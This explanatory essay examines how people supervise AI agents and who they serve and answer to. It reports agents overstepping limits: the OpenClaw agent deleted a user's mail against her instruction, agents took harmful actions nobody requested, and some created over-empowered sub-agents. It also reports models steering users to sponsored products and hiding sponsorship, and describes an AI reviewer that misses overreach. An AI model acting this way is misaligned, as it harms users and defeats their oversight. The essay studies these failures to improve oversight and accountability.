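The likely cause was the size of the real inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, which apparently dropped the instruction to wait. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Compaction could still be the cause, because a model writes its answer from whatever is in its context at that moment, and by then the context included Yue's complaint.

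Yue had done much of what a careful user should do by testing the agent first and giving it a clear rule. But the rule was only a sentence in the agent's context. Permission to delete mail was a setting, so it remained in force after the rule was lost. If she had been able to let the agent read mail but not delete it, losing the rule would not have harmed her inbox. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were also little evidence of how the agent would behave on one large enough to trigger compaction.

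### Forms of supervision

Users can supervise an agent before, during and after its work, and every method has a characteristic weakness:

| Form of supervision | What the tenant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Reads every email before the agent sends it | Takes a lot of time, and attention fades |
| Approval of a plan | Agrees that the agent will write twice and then go to court | The agent may depart from the plan, or events may overtake it |
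| Limits on permissions | Lets the agent read mail and write drafts but not send them | Also blocks harmless actions, and cannot tell a kind letter from a harsh one |
| Interruption | Stops the agent after an angry reply | The tenant has to be watching, and the stop command has to work |
| Review afterwards | Reads the sent mail on Sunday | Cannot recall a letter or undo a settlement |

People change how they combine these methods as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that, in measurements Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each step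 in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In a text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, Anthropic attributes the change to gradually growing trust, but adds that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit their preference for greater independence.

Users also tend to decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Users who seemed to be experts gave the agent more to do at a time, typically 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. An AI system classified the decisions and the users' expertise, so the percentages are approximate.

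In much programming, users can safely decide what to do and leave the rest to the agent, because they often care whether a program works and not how the agent wrote it. In the deposit dispute, the method also matters in itself, and the tenant may care as much about whether to threaten a lawsuit as about recovering the money.

Dizon and colleagues let students either work through an ordinary interface or ask an AI assistant. Students did not systematically avoid delegating riskier operations such as deletions, and how much they delegated varied far more from person to person than from task to task. The records were only test data, so students may have had little reason to be careful. Still, the result suggests that a product should restrict dangerous actions by default instead of relying on each user to do it.

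### Approval fatigue

Approving every step may give users less control than it appears to, because people who get many requests develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A working day can produce dozens or hundreds of these requests.

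Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. An attentive user would do the same if 97 per cent of the actions were fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

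The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. But the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue. People seem to pay more attention to whole plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans. Part of that difference may reflect taste, because users can dislike a plan that contains no mistakes.

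Many users respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Requesting approval too often can therefore leave users with less control than requesting it rarely.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions again. The second model caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed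 in other ways.

Danger is also easier to detect than a lack of consent. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the model missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Such a reviewer might stop an agent from emptying the tenant's bank account but would probably allow a settlement of 900 dollars after the tenant had written "get this sorted".

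### How many agents one person can supervise

Even a person who never tired could supervise only so many agents. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can direct the fan-out:

fan-out = activity time / attention time

Activity time is how long an agent works, and attention time is how much of the user's attention that work needs. If 60 minutes of work need 10 minutes of attention, one person can direct at most six agents (a fan-out of six), which would take up the user's whole hour. If the user also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the attention time rises to 12 minutes and the maximum fan-out falls to five. Some agents may also have to wait if several need attention at once.

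Faster agents do not remove this limit. If an agent finishes the same work in 20 minutes but still needs 10 minutes of the user's attention, the fan-out falls from six to two. Two fast agents complete as many tasks an hour as six slow ones, because the user only has time to deal with six tasks.

To get more done, the user has to give each task less attention. Clearer instructions and automatic tests can save time without weakening supervision, but careless reading saves time too. In either case, halving the attention time per task to five minutes raises the fan-out, the number of agents per person, from six to 12. A high fan-out therefore doesn't show that anyone is supervising the agents well.

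*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares the number of AI agents a person can oversee to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can manage effectively. Research on human organisations shows that this number depends on the goal and the field. The paper adds that sensitive tasks may justify closer and more expensive oversight, and that the important question is how many agents a person can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue or too many errors. For example, one person could perhaps supervise 20 agents that search for flats, but only one or two that negotiate legal settlements.

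### Chains of agents

Agents can also delegate to other agents. The tenant's agent might ask a sub-agent to find anything that strengthens the case against the landlord. The sub-agent might ask another to contact the landlord's former tenants. Each request follows sensibly from the one before, but the first agent never passed on the instruction to keep things friendly, and several strangers now know about the dispute.

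Restrictions can disappear quickly over repeated handovers. If each handover independently has a 95 per cent chance of preserving a restriction, the restriction has an 86 per cent chance of surviving three handovers and a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten.

Tomašev and colleagues explain the danger with the zone of indifference, a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically. An AI model's zone is wide, because the model generally complies with any request that its safety training and standing instructions don't rule out. A chain of agents can therefore pass along small misunderstandings without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents learn to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then challenge it or ask a human to confirm it. This would bring back some of the questions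 that delegation was meant to avoid, so it would help only if agents asked them selectively.

A sub-agent also has trouble telling what the user authorised. Anthropic's engineers point out that it receives the main agent's request where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks fully authorised. They therefore have the reviewing model compare the task with the user's request when the main agent hands it over, while that comparison is still possible. The model checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read during the task has misled it.

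Stopping a chain of agents is harder than stopping one. If the tenant cancels the main agent, the sub-agents may continue writing to former tenants unless the system cancels their permissions too. Users may not know the sub-agents exist. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 failures, of which only 42 involved agents that had created unnecessary sub-agents or given them too much power. But their survey participants considered this type of failure serious and hard to notice, so reports of it on Reddit may be rare partly because few people see it happen.

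### Whether control has to shrink as agents do more

As agents take more actions for each minute of a person's limited attention, the share of actions that the person examines must fall. This does not necessarily mean that the person loses control. The growing use of sessions without manual approval is, however, consistent with the view that people must choose between agents that do a lot and agents they can control, and are choosing the first.

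But the share of actions a person examines is a poor measure of control. Over three weeks, the tenant's agent might take 300 actions, mostly reading or searching. The tenant may need to make only four decisions: what the first letter says, which documents the landlord sees, whether to accept an offer, and whether to sue. At ten minutes each, these would take 40 minutes, a small part of the six hours the tenant would otherwise have spent. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

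Well-placed checks can also make better use of the user's attention. A limit on permissions applies to every action, however tired the user is. Mittal and colleagues recommend that agents preview their work before they begin, organise progress reports around the user's goals instead of listing every action in order, and afterwards provide evidence such as screenshots, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. In the deposit dispute, a preview could show the tenant that the agent planned to attach a bank statement, a detail the tenant would probably miss in a log of 300 actions.

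These checks have limits too. About 11.5 per cent of the failures on Reddit involved agents departing from the expected course of the work, often after the user had approved a plan, so someone still has to compare the result with the plan. Approval can also mean little if the user adopts whatever the agent favours. In a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, experts did this on 86 per cent of analytical decisions. A check on important decisions works only if someone can identify them in advance.

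The pessimistic view is therefore right that users will examine individual steps less and less, but they can still control the outcome where the important decisions are few, easy to recognise and able to wait for an answer. Payments, settlements and court filings usually meet these conditions, but tone does not. If the agent sends 12 letters, each slightly colder than the tenant would have written, the landlord may become less willing to renew the sister's lease, even though no single letter would have justified an interruption.

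## Whose interests the agent serves

Approving every important decision gives the tenant little protection if the agent has already left out the best option. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and for $425, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within its mandate, and the user may never learn that the lower price existed. A human delegate who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Each user loses only $25, but a million such purchases would cost users $25 million.

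### How a provider shapes the agent

Several parties besides the user steer an AI agent, though users see only their own instructions. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the developer that builds the harness. One company may do all three.

Training has the deepest influence because the provider uses it to form the way the model reasons. Someone who wants to corrupt a lawyer has to bribe or persuade a person whose reasoning is already formed. If training rewarded quick settlements, the tenant's agent might favour accepting the landlord's 900 dollars without being told to, and no one could tell why from its log.

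Hidden instructions are easier to change. A developer usually places a system prompt, which the user doesn't see, before the user's request. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a related paper, notes that developers' instructions override users' for safety and security. A commercial instruction, such as one to recommend a partner's hotels, could get the same priority. The provider also sets defaults that few users change, such as which shops the agent searches first and how much computing it uses on a request.

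Advertisers already pay to appear in AI products, mostly next to the answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its responses to eligible users of its Free and Go plans, and Google may show them above or below its AI search summaries and, in some markets, within them. The paper found no publicly documented product with an open auction for placing sponsored content in the generated text itself.

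The incentive to go further is clearest when the provider also owns a shop. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon merged it into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's full shopping history. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives. Amazon therefore has a conflict of interest, though this doesn't show that it has exploited it.

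### Experiments on sponsors, first offers and self-preference

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle conflicts between users and advertisers. In one test, a model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and its instructions gently suggested favouring the sponsor. According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Cheong and colleagues add that models also concealed sponsorship, and that they promoted payday loans when their system prompts told them to.

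*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objected that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, not that the companies' products steer anyone, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one for the traveller. Both points are fair. But the experiment does show how little a provider would have to do, since one mild sentence was enough to make most of the models act against their users' financial interests. The large differences between models also suggest that training can make an agent harder to steer in this way.

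Users can sometimes counteract a sponsor's influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on twelve models and found that a request of a sentence or two (about thirty tokens) removed the effect in all of them. This remedy did not cover harmful sponsored products, and it requires the user to suspect that something is wrong.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an ebook to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational agent built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time with search, hardly more than the books' share of the catalogue, and 61.2 per cent of the time with an agent that promoted them.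 "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10 per cent of participants detected the promotion. The effect could be smaller for expensive purchases, since people may care less about a free ebook than about a flight. But these participants made the final choice themselves, and the effect could be larger when someone delegates the whole purchase.

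Agents can also favour an option because of where or when it appears. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the conditions, and almost never accepted the third. Sellers in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a weaker bias when agents chose between two products. They picked the one listed first in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when other signals were weak. Whoever controls the order of the list could charge sellers for the first position.

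More reasoning seems to reduce this bias. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that AI agents search more extensively than human shoppers, and that position affects their choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. Reasoning costs the provider money, so users of cheap or free plans may get a more biased agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the type of position bias differs widely between models, so a provider can change what its users buy by updating the model. Sellers who tailored their listings to AI buyers gained an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share.

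There is much less evidence that agents favour their own provider's products. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that three models, when used through their public websites, paired their own names with positive words. GPT-4o did not do so consistently through its programming interface, possibly because it lacked information about its identity there. Word associations are also weak evidence of how an agent would choose purchases. The blog post *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class in which Claude Code, when asked to assemble a council of five companies' models, always made Claude the chairman. The anecdote is suggestive, but a programmer could have seen the choice in the code and changed it.

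### Whether an agent can owe its user loyalty

The law already deals with such temptations in human delegates. Under US agency law, a human delegate must act solely for the principal, take no secret profit, keep confidences, disclose important facts, take reasonable care and obey lawful instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose extending the duty of loyalty to the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. The companies would have four main obligations:

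1. Disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent.
2. Not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

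They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because the user may never see the options the agent passed over. The failure of the "Sponsored" labels in the ebook experiments supports their argument.

Legal scholars disagree about whether such duties require new legislation. According to Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, providers of consumer AI products generally don't accept them in their standard terms. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On that view, it is not the legal agent of either. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that courts would treat the provider as the user's agent, because a principal must directly control an agent's actions. They therefore want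 a statute or regulation.

Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks courts can start imposing fiduciary duties now, because they have long recognised fiduciary relationships case by case. He would also stop companies from disclaiming the duties in their terms of service. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers exercise discretion over users' interests and encourage users to rely on them, and that this undertaking can create a fiduciary duty even where no formal agency exists. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether inviting a user's trust is enough to create the duty, or whether the user must also have control.

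*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that the law can hold companies, rather than their software, to a standard of loyalty, in reply to the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. However, Pei (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Agents*, reviews 62 academic, policy and practitioner sources and finds that expectations of loyalty increasingly focus on the AI agent itself, as distinct from its provider, often with the user as its principal. This view can hide the control that the provider keeps. It may also make users responsible for things they cannot control, while giving the software duties that are vague or even hollow.

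In the case of the $450 purchase, nobody has to repay the $25 if the software alone breached a duty. If the user is a principal in full control of a loyal agent, only the user seems to be to blame. But if the provider owed the duty, it has to account for its deal with the seller. Pei's objection is therefore strong against placing duties on software, but it largely doesn't apply to Genasci Smith and colleagues, who place them on companies. Similarly, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" and wants to rework the duty of loyalty to take account of their influence.

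Enforcement would still be difficult. Few users would discover a breach, and fewer would sue over $25. A duty of care also needs a standard of competence, and Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the standards a profession sets for its members. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would prohibit agents from benefiting at their users' expense. A regulator could test thousands of purchases and find a pattern that no single customer could see.

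Complete loyalty to the user would be undesirable. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns of an "AI henchman" that carries out harmful or illegal orders. A provider that stops a tenant's agent from forging a receipt protects the landlord. Making the agent favour a partner's removal company also restricts its loyalty to the tenant, but this is self-dealing because it protects only the provider's revenue.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. This is close to what a fiduciary would promise, but OpenAI can rewrite the document, as it did in October. A legal duty would bind OpenAI even when breaking it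 had become profitable, and would give users a legal claim against the company.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Legal duties still leave the company in control of the agent. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that users should have control instead. They distinguish between a representative who acts for one side, such as a lawyer, and a go-between who deals with both, such as a matchmaker. Large platforms are go-betweens that pursue their own interests and decide what the two sides can do. A platform agent would extend this role to almost everything its user does online. An agent advocate would act only for the user, and would ideally run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

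Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the default, because the platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They fear these agents would be harder to resist than today's advertising, which works on statistical patterns and leaves most individuals unaffected. An agent that has handled someone's messages and purchases for years could tailor its influence to that person. Its user would also have less reason to compare prices independently, and would lose a well-informed assistant by switching providers.

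An advocate could instead block tracking, combine messages from several services and move its user's business to a better marketplace. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues recommend public access to capable open models and computing power, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. They also propose credentials that show what an agent can do and who is accountable for it.

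Users might prefer platform agents for their convenience, and a company that begins by building advocates might later sell its users' attention. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents fall on a spectrum between the two kinds, and that any movement towards the user's side is worthwhile. This answers the objection about convenience better than the one about selling attention. A start-up has the same reasons as Amazon to accept a seller's commission, so an advocate will keep serving its users only if they can inspect it, replace it or enforce a duty against its provider.

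### The dispute over access to platforms

Even a loyal agent is of little use if websites block it. Amazon, for example, has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for such disputes. Under delegation, people who may use a service themselves may ordinarily use it through an authorised agent. Transparency requires agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Proportional restriction allows a platform to limit agents only if the limit addresses a concrete risk, is the least restrictive one that works, and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks.

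Platforms have serious reasons for restricting agents. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. Agents may also help fraudsters, expose other people's data, or overwhelm communities that rely on volunteers. In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers banned TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that was writing and editing articles. Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions where there is evidence of harm, but don't think trouble from some agents justifies banning all of them.

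Pattison and colleagues are less sympathetic to platforms that want to protect their advertising, and point out that people are already allowed to use ad blockers. But people who use ad blockers still visit the website, whereas people who use an agent may not, so the comparison doesn't show how free websites would pay their costs. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could make small payments for content.

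Platforms also argue that they own their servers and can decide who uses them. They can, for example, stop a customer from lending an account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself. But the agent's provider may benefit by collecting fees and data. Pattison and colleagues' argument therefore depends on their rule that an agent must not gather training data for its provider while doing tasks for a user.

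*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines how the dispute affects investment. Suppose adapting an agent to a shop's website costs the developer 60 dollars per customer and creates 100 dollars of value, a net gain of 40. Once the developer has spent the money, a shop that can block the agent might demand half the value for letting it in. That leaves 50 dollars for the developer and the customer, less than the 60 already spent. If they foresee this, they won't adapt the agent, and nobody gets the 40 dollars. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

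A guaranteed right to use agents would solve the hold-up problem but create a security problem. A developer who doesn't bear the harm to other customers has little reason to spend another $5 on security, even if that would prevent $20 of harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which a platform would have to admit agents that meet standards for authorisation, security, auditing, data use and traffic, but could refuse the rest. They use simulations to illustrate how this could reduce losses, but don't estimate the effect in any real dispute.

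Pattison and colleagues put more of the burden on the platform, which must justify its restrictions, while Zhang and Xu require the agent to qualify first. The better rule may depend on the service. A shopping agent mainly handles its own user's business, but an agent in a messaging app also reads what other people wrote, which was an issue in a dispute between the Chinese app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. Certification seems more appropriate for messaging apps. But if platforms wrote the standards, they could set them high enough to regain their veto.

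### Power that someone else can withdraw

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. He describes freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices, without having to respect one's interests. His standard example is a slave who can do as they like only because a kind master allows it. A Roman slave who ran a business with a peculium, a fund granted by the owner, was in this position because the owner could take it back.

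A user's agent depends on the permission of both its provider, which can change or withdraw it, and the platforms it uses, which can lock it out. Kapoor and colleagues similarly write that people who can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between are subject to its arbitrary power. People in this position may change their behaviour even before that power is used against them. For example, a shopkeeper whose orders all pass through one company's agent might hesitate to criticise that company in public.

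Relying on a power that another person can withdraw is not always a case of domination. If it were, hardly anyone would be free, since lawyers can resign and bakers can close. It depends on how much the person would lose and whether the other party has to answer for the withdrawal. A lawyer who resigns in the middle of a case normally has to give reasonable notice and hand over the client's papers. An AI provider with the same duties could still end the service, but less arbitrarily. The 1,200 dollars that the tenant has already recovered are secure, but their ability to win the next dispute is their own only to the extent that they could replace the agent or contest its loss.

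Competition can make replacement cheap. If another agent could take over the deposit dispute after an hour of explanation, losing the first would cost the tenant about 25 dollars of their time. Without a replacement, they could lose the whole claim. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and agents on the user's own machine could reduce the dependence further, but each option leaves something in place:

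| Source of dependence | Rival provider | Open-weight model at another host | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and paid placement | Switching helps if users can detect them | The host can still add them | The user controls the instructions |
| Biases from training | Differ between models | Remain, though outsiders can study and retrain the model | Remain, though outsiders can study and retrain the model |
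| Withdrawal or sudden change | The user can leave but may lose the agent's memory | Another host can run the same version | Nobody can remotely withdraw the copy |
| Blocking by platforms | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Competition works best against faults that customers can see, such as a high price. People who can't tell that an agent is promoting a sponsor's books have no reason to switch to another. Published tests could help. If tests showed that one agent recommends the expensive flight 83 per cent of the time and another that costs the same does so 28 per cent of the time, customers might well avoid the first. A right to take the agent's memory to another provider would also make switching easier.

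Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which matters little for a deposit letter but more for a difficult lawsuit. Licences may also restrict their use, and Kapoor and colleagues expected platform companies to forbid the use of their models in agents that take revenue from them. Most people won't set up a model themselves, so they would depend on small companies to do it, though they could switch companies and keep the same model.

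An agent that runs at home may still rely on a model that runs elsewhere. OpenClaw's harness can run on a user's own computer while sending each step to a model in a provider's data centre, and the provider can still change or withdraw that model. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues thought that effective advocates would remain too demanding to run on personal devices for some time. Even a user with enough computing power would need the shop, the bank and the messaging service to give the agent access.

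## Who answers for what the agent does

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity began as a dispute over access to Amazon's store, but it required the courts to decide who is acting when an AI agent shops for someone. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find and buy products on Amazon for its user. If the Assistant uses Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, Amazon might blame the user who instructed it or Perplexity, which built it. The same question of blame arises when an agent accepts a bad contract, damages someone's data or tells a lie.

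### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

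The result depended on how Comet works. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity, divides the system into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer, requests and displays pages, and is the only part that communicates with Amazon. The Assistant runs inside the browser, examines the displayed page, and sends information about it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's instructions. AI systems on those servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. The user's Amazon password stays on the user's device.

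On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found it likely that Perplexity had broken the law because Amazon had not authorised its access, even if Amazon's customers had (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). She relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' social media accounts in one place. Her order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained (Jones Day, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

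Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied to the appeals court that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity had also said, in a public post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, that Amazon was denying people the right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". At the hearing in June, one judge suggested that users might be giving Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia.

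The court left most of these comparisons unresolved. On 4 August it cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, explains that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not access them on Perplexity's behalf either, because the statute applies to people. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", the court wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). On this reasoning, the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

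The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken the hacking law, its users might have committed a crime by helping. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the August ruling stands.

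The court stated that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable for other wrongs, such as interfering with Amazon's property. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. Two agents could therefore run the same errand on the same instruction, and only the developer whose browser runs in a data centre instead of on a laptop would be at risk, though where the browser runs has little to do with who made the decisions. The location could matter for Meta's Muse, which keeps working after its user closes the app and so presumably runs at least partly on Meta's computers.

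Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray show that this is a serious threat with the case of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. HiQ won an important ruling under the hacking law in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon has now turned to contract law as well. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling rests on the technical description the judges accepted, so evidence that the description was wrong could change the result. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before the filing, telling customers that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they agreed to.

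That notice is addressed to users, and the ruling increases their legal risk. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts McCarthy's post, asks what users' legal position is if Perplexity is not the one accessing Amazon. A shopper who ignores Amazon's conditions may be breaking a contract that few shoppers have read. Goldman sees no easy answer, because websites need some power to keep out attackers but tend to claim more than they need.

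### Why agency law fits software badly

The blog post *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticised the March injunction for ignoring that Comet's agent acts as the user's delegated representative. Courts have detailed rules for human representatives, and a dispute over the tenant's deposit shows how those rules work.

Suppose the tenant asks a friend to negotiate, tells her to accept no less than $1,100, and writes to the landlord, "She speaks for me." The friend accepts $700. She had no actual authority to do so, because she knew the tenant's minimum, but the tenant's message led the landlord to reasonably believe that she did. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It makes the settlement binding on the tenant, who can claim the lost $400 from the friend. If the tenant had never written to the landlord or done anything else to suggest that the friend could settle, the settlement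 would not bind the tenant, and the friend might owe the landlord compensation for implying that she had authority.

If an AI agent uses the tenant's email account to accept $700, a court would probably treat the message as the tenant's own. The tenant could then seek the $400 only from the provider, whose terms may exclude the claim. If the court released the tenant, the landlord would be in the same position. Hobbes's rule that a representative without authority binds only himself doesn't help either of them, because the agent has no money of its own to pay them.

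The law of agency also has no settled rule on whether people count as knowing what their software has processed. A human delegate's knowledge generally counts as the principal's, so a client can't escape a deadline by saying that only the lawyer had read the letter. But an AI agent may have gone through ten years of a tenant's email in a minute. It would be harsh to treat the tenant as knowing everything in it, but if none of it counted, people would benefit from leaving bad news for software to read.

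Accidents raise a further problem. An employer is liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer took every precaution. This is vicarious liability, and it requires a wrong by the employee. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot be careless in the legal sense. A comment in the American Law Institute's restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which would make the tenant liable only for the tenant's own carelessness. Suppose the tenant's agent wrecks the landlord's booking records while submitting a form on his website. Each comparison leads to a different person paying:

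| What the court compares the agent to | Who would normally pay the landlord |
|---|---|
| A tool | The tenant, but only if the tenant used it carelessly |
| An employee | The tenant, however careful the tenant was |
| An independent contractor | The contractor, which in practice would mean the provider |
| A defective product | The manufacturer, if product law covers this kind of loss |

Treating the agent like an employee protects the landlord best, but it makes the tenant liable for faults that only the provider can find and fix. This approach is much fairer for a company that runs a thousand agents for profit. It resembles Ulpian's reasoning that Roman shop owners had to answer for their managers because they benefited from them.

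### Contracts that software makes

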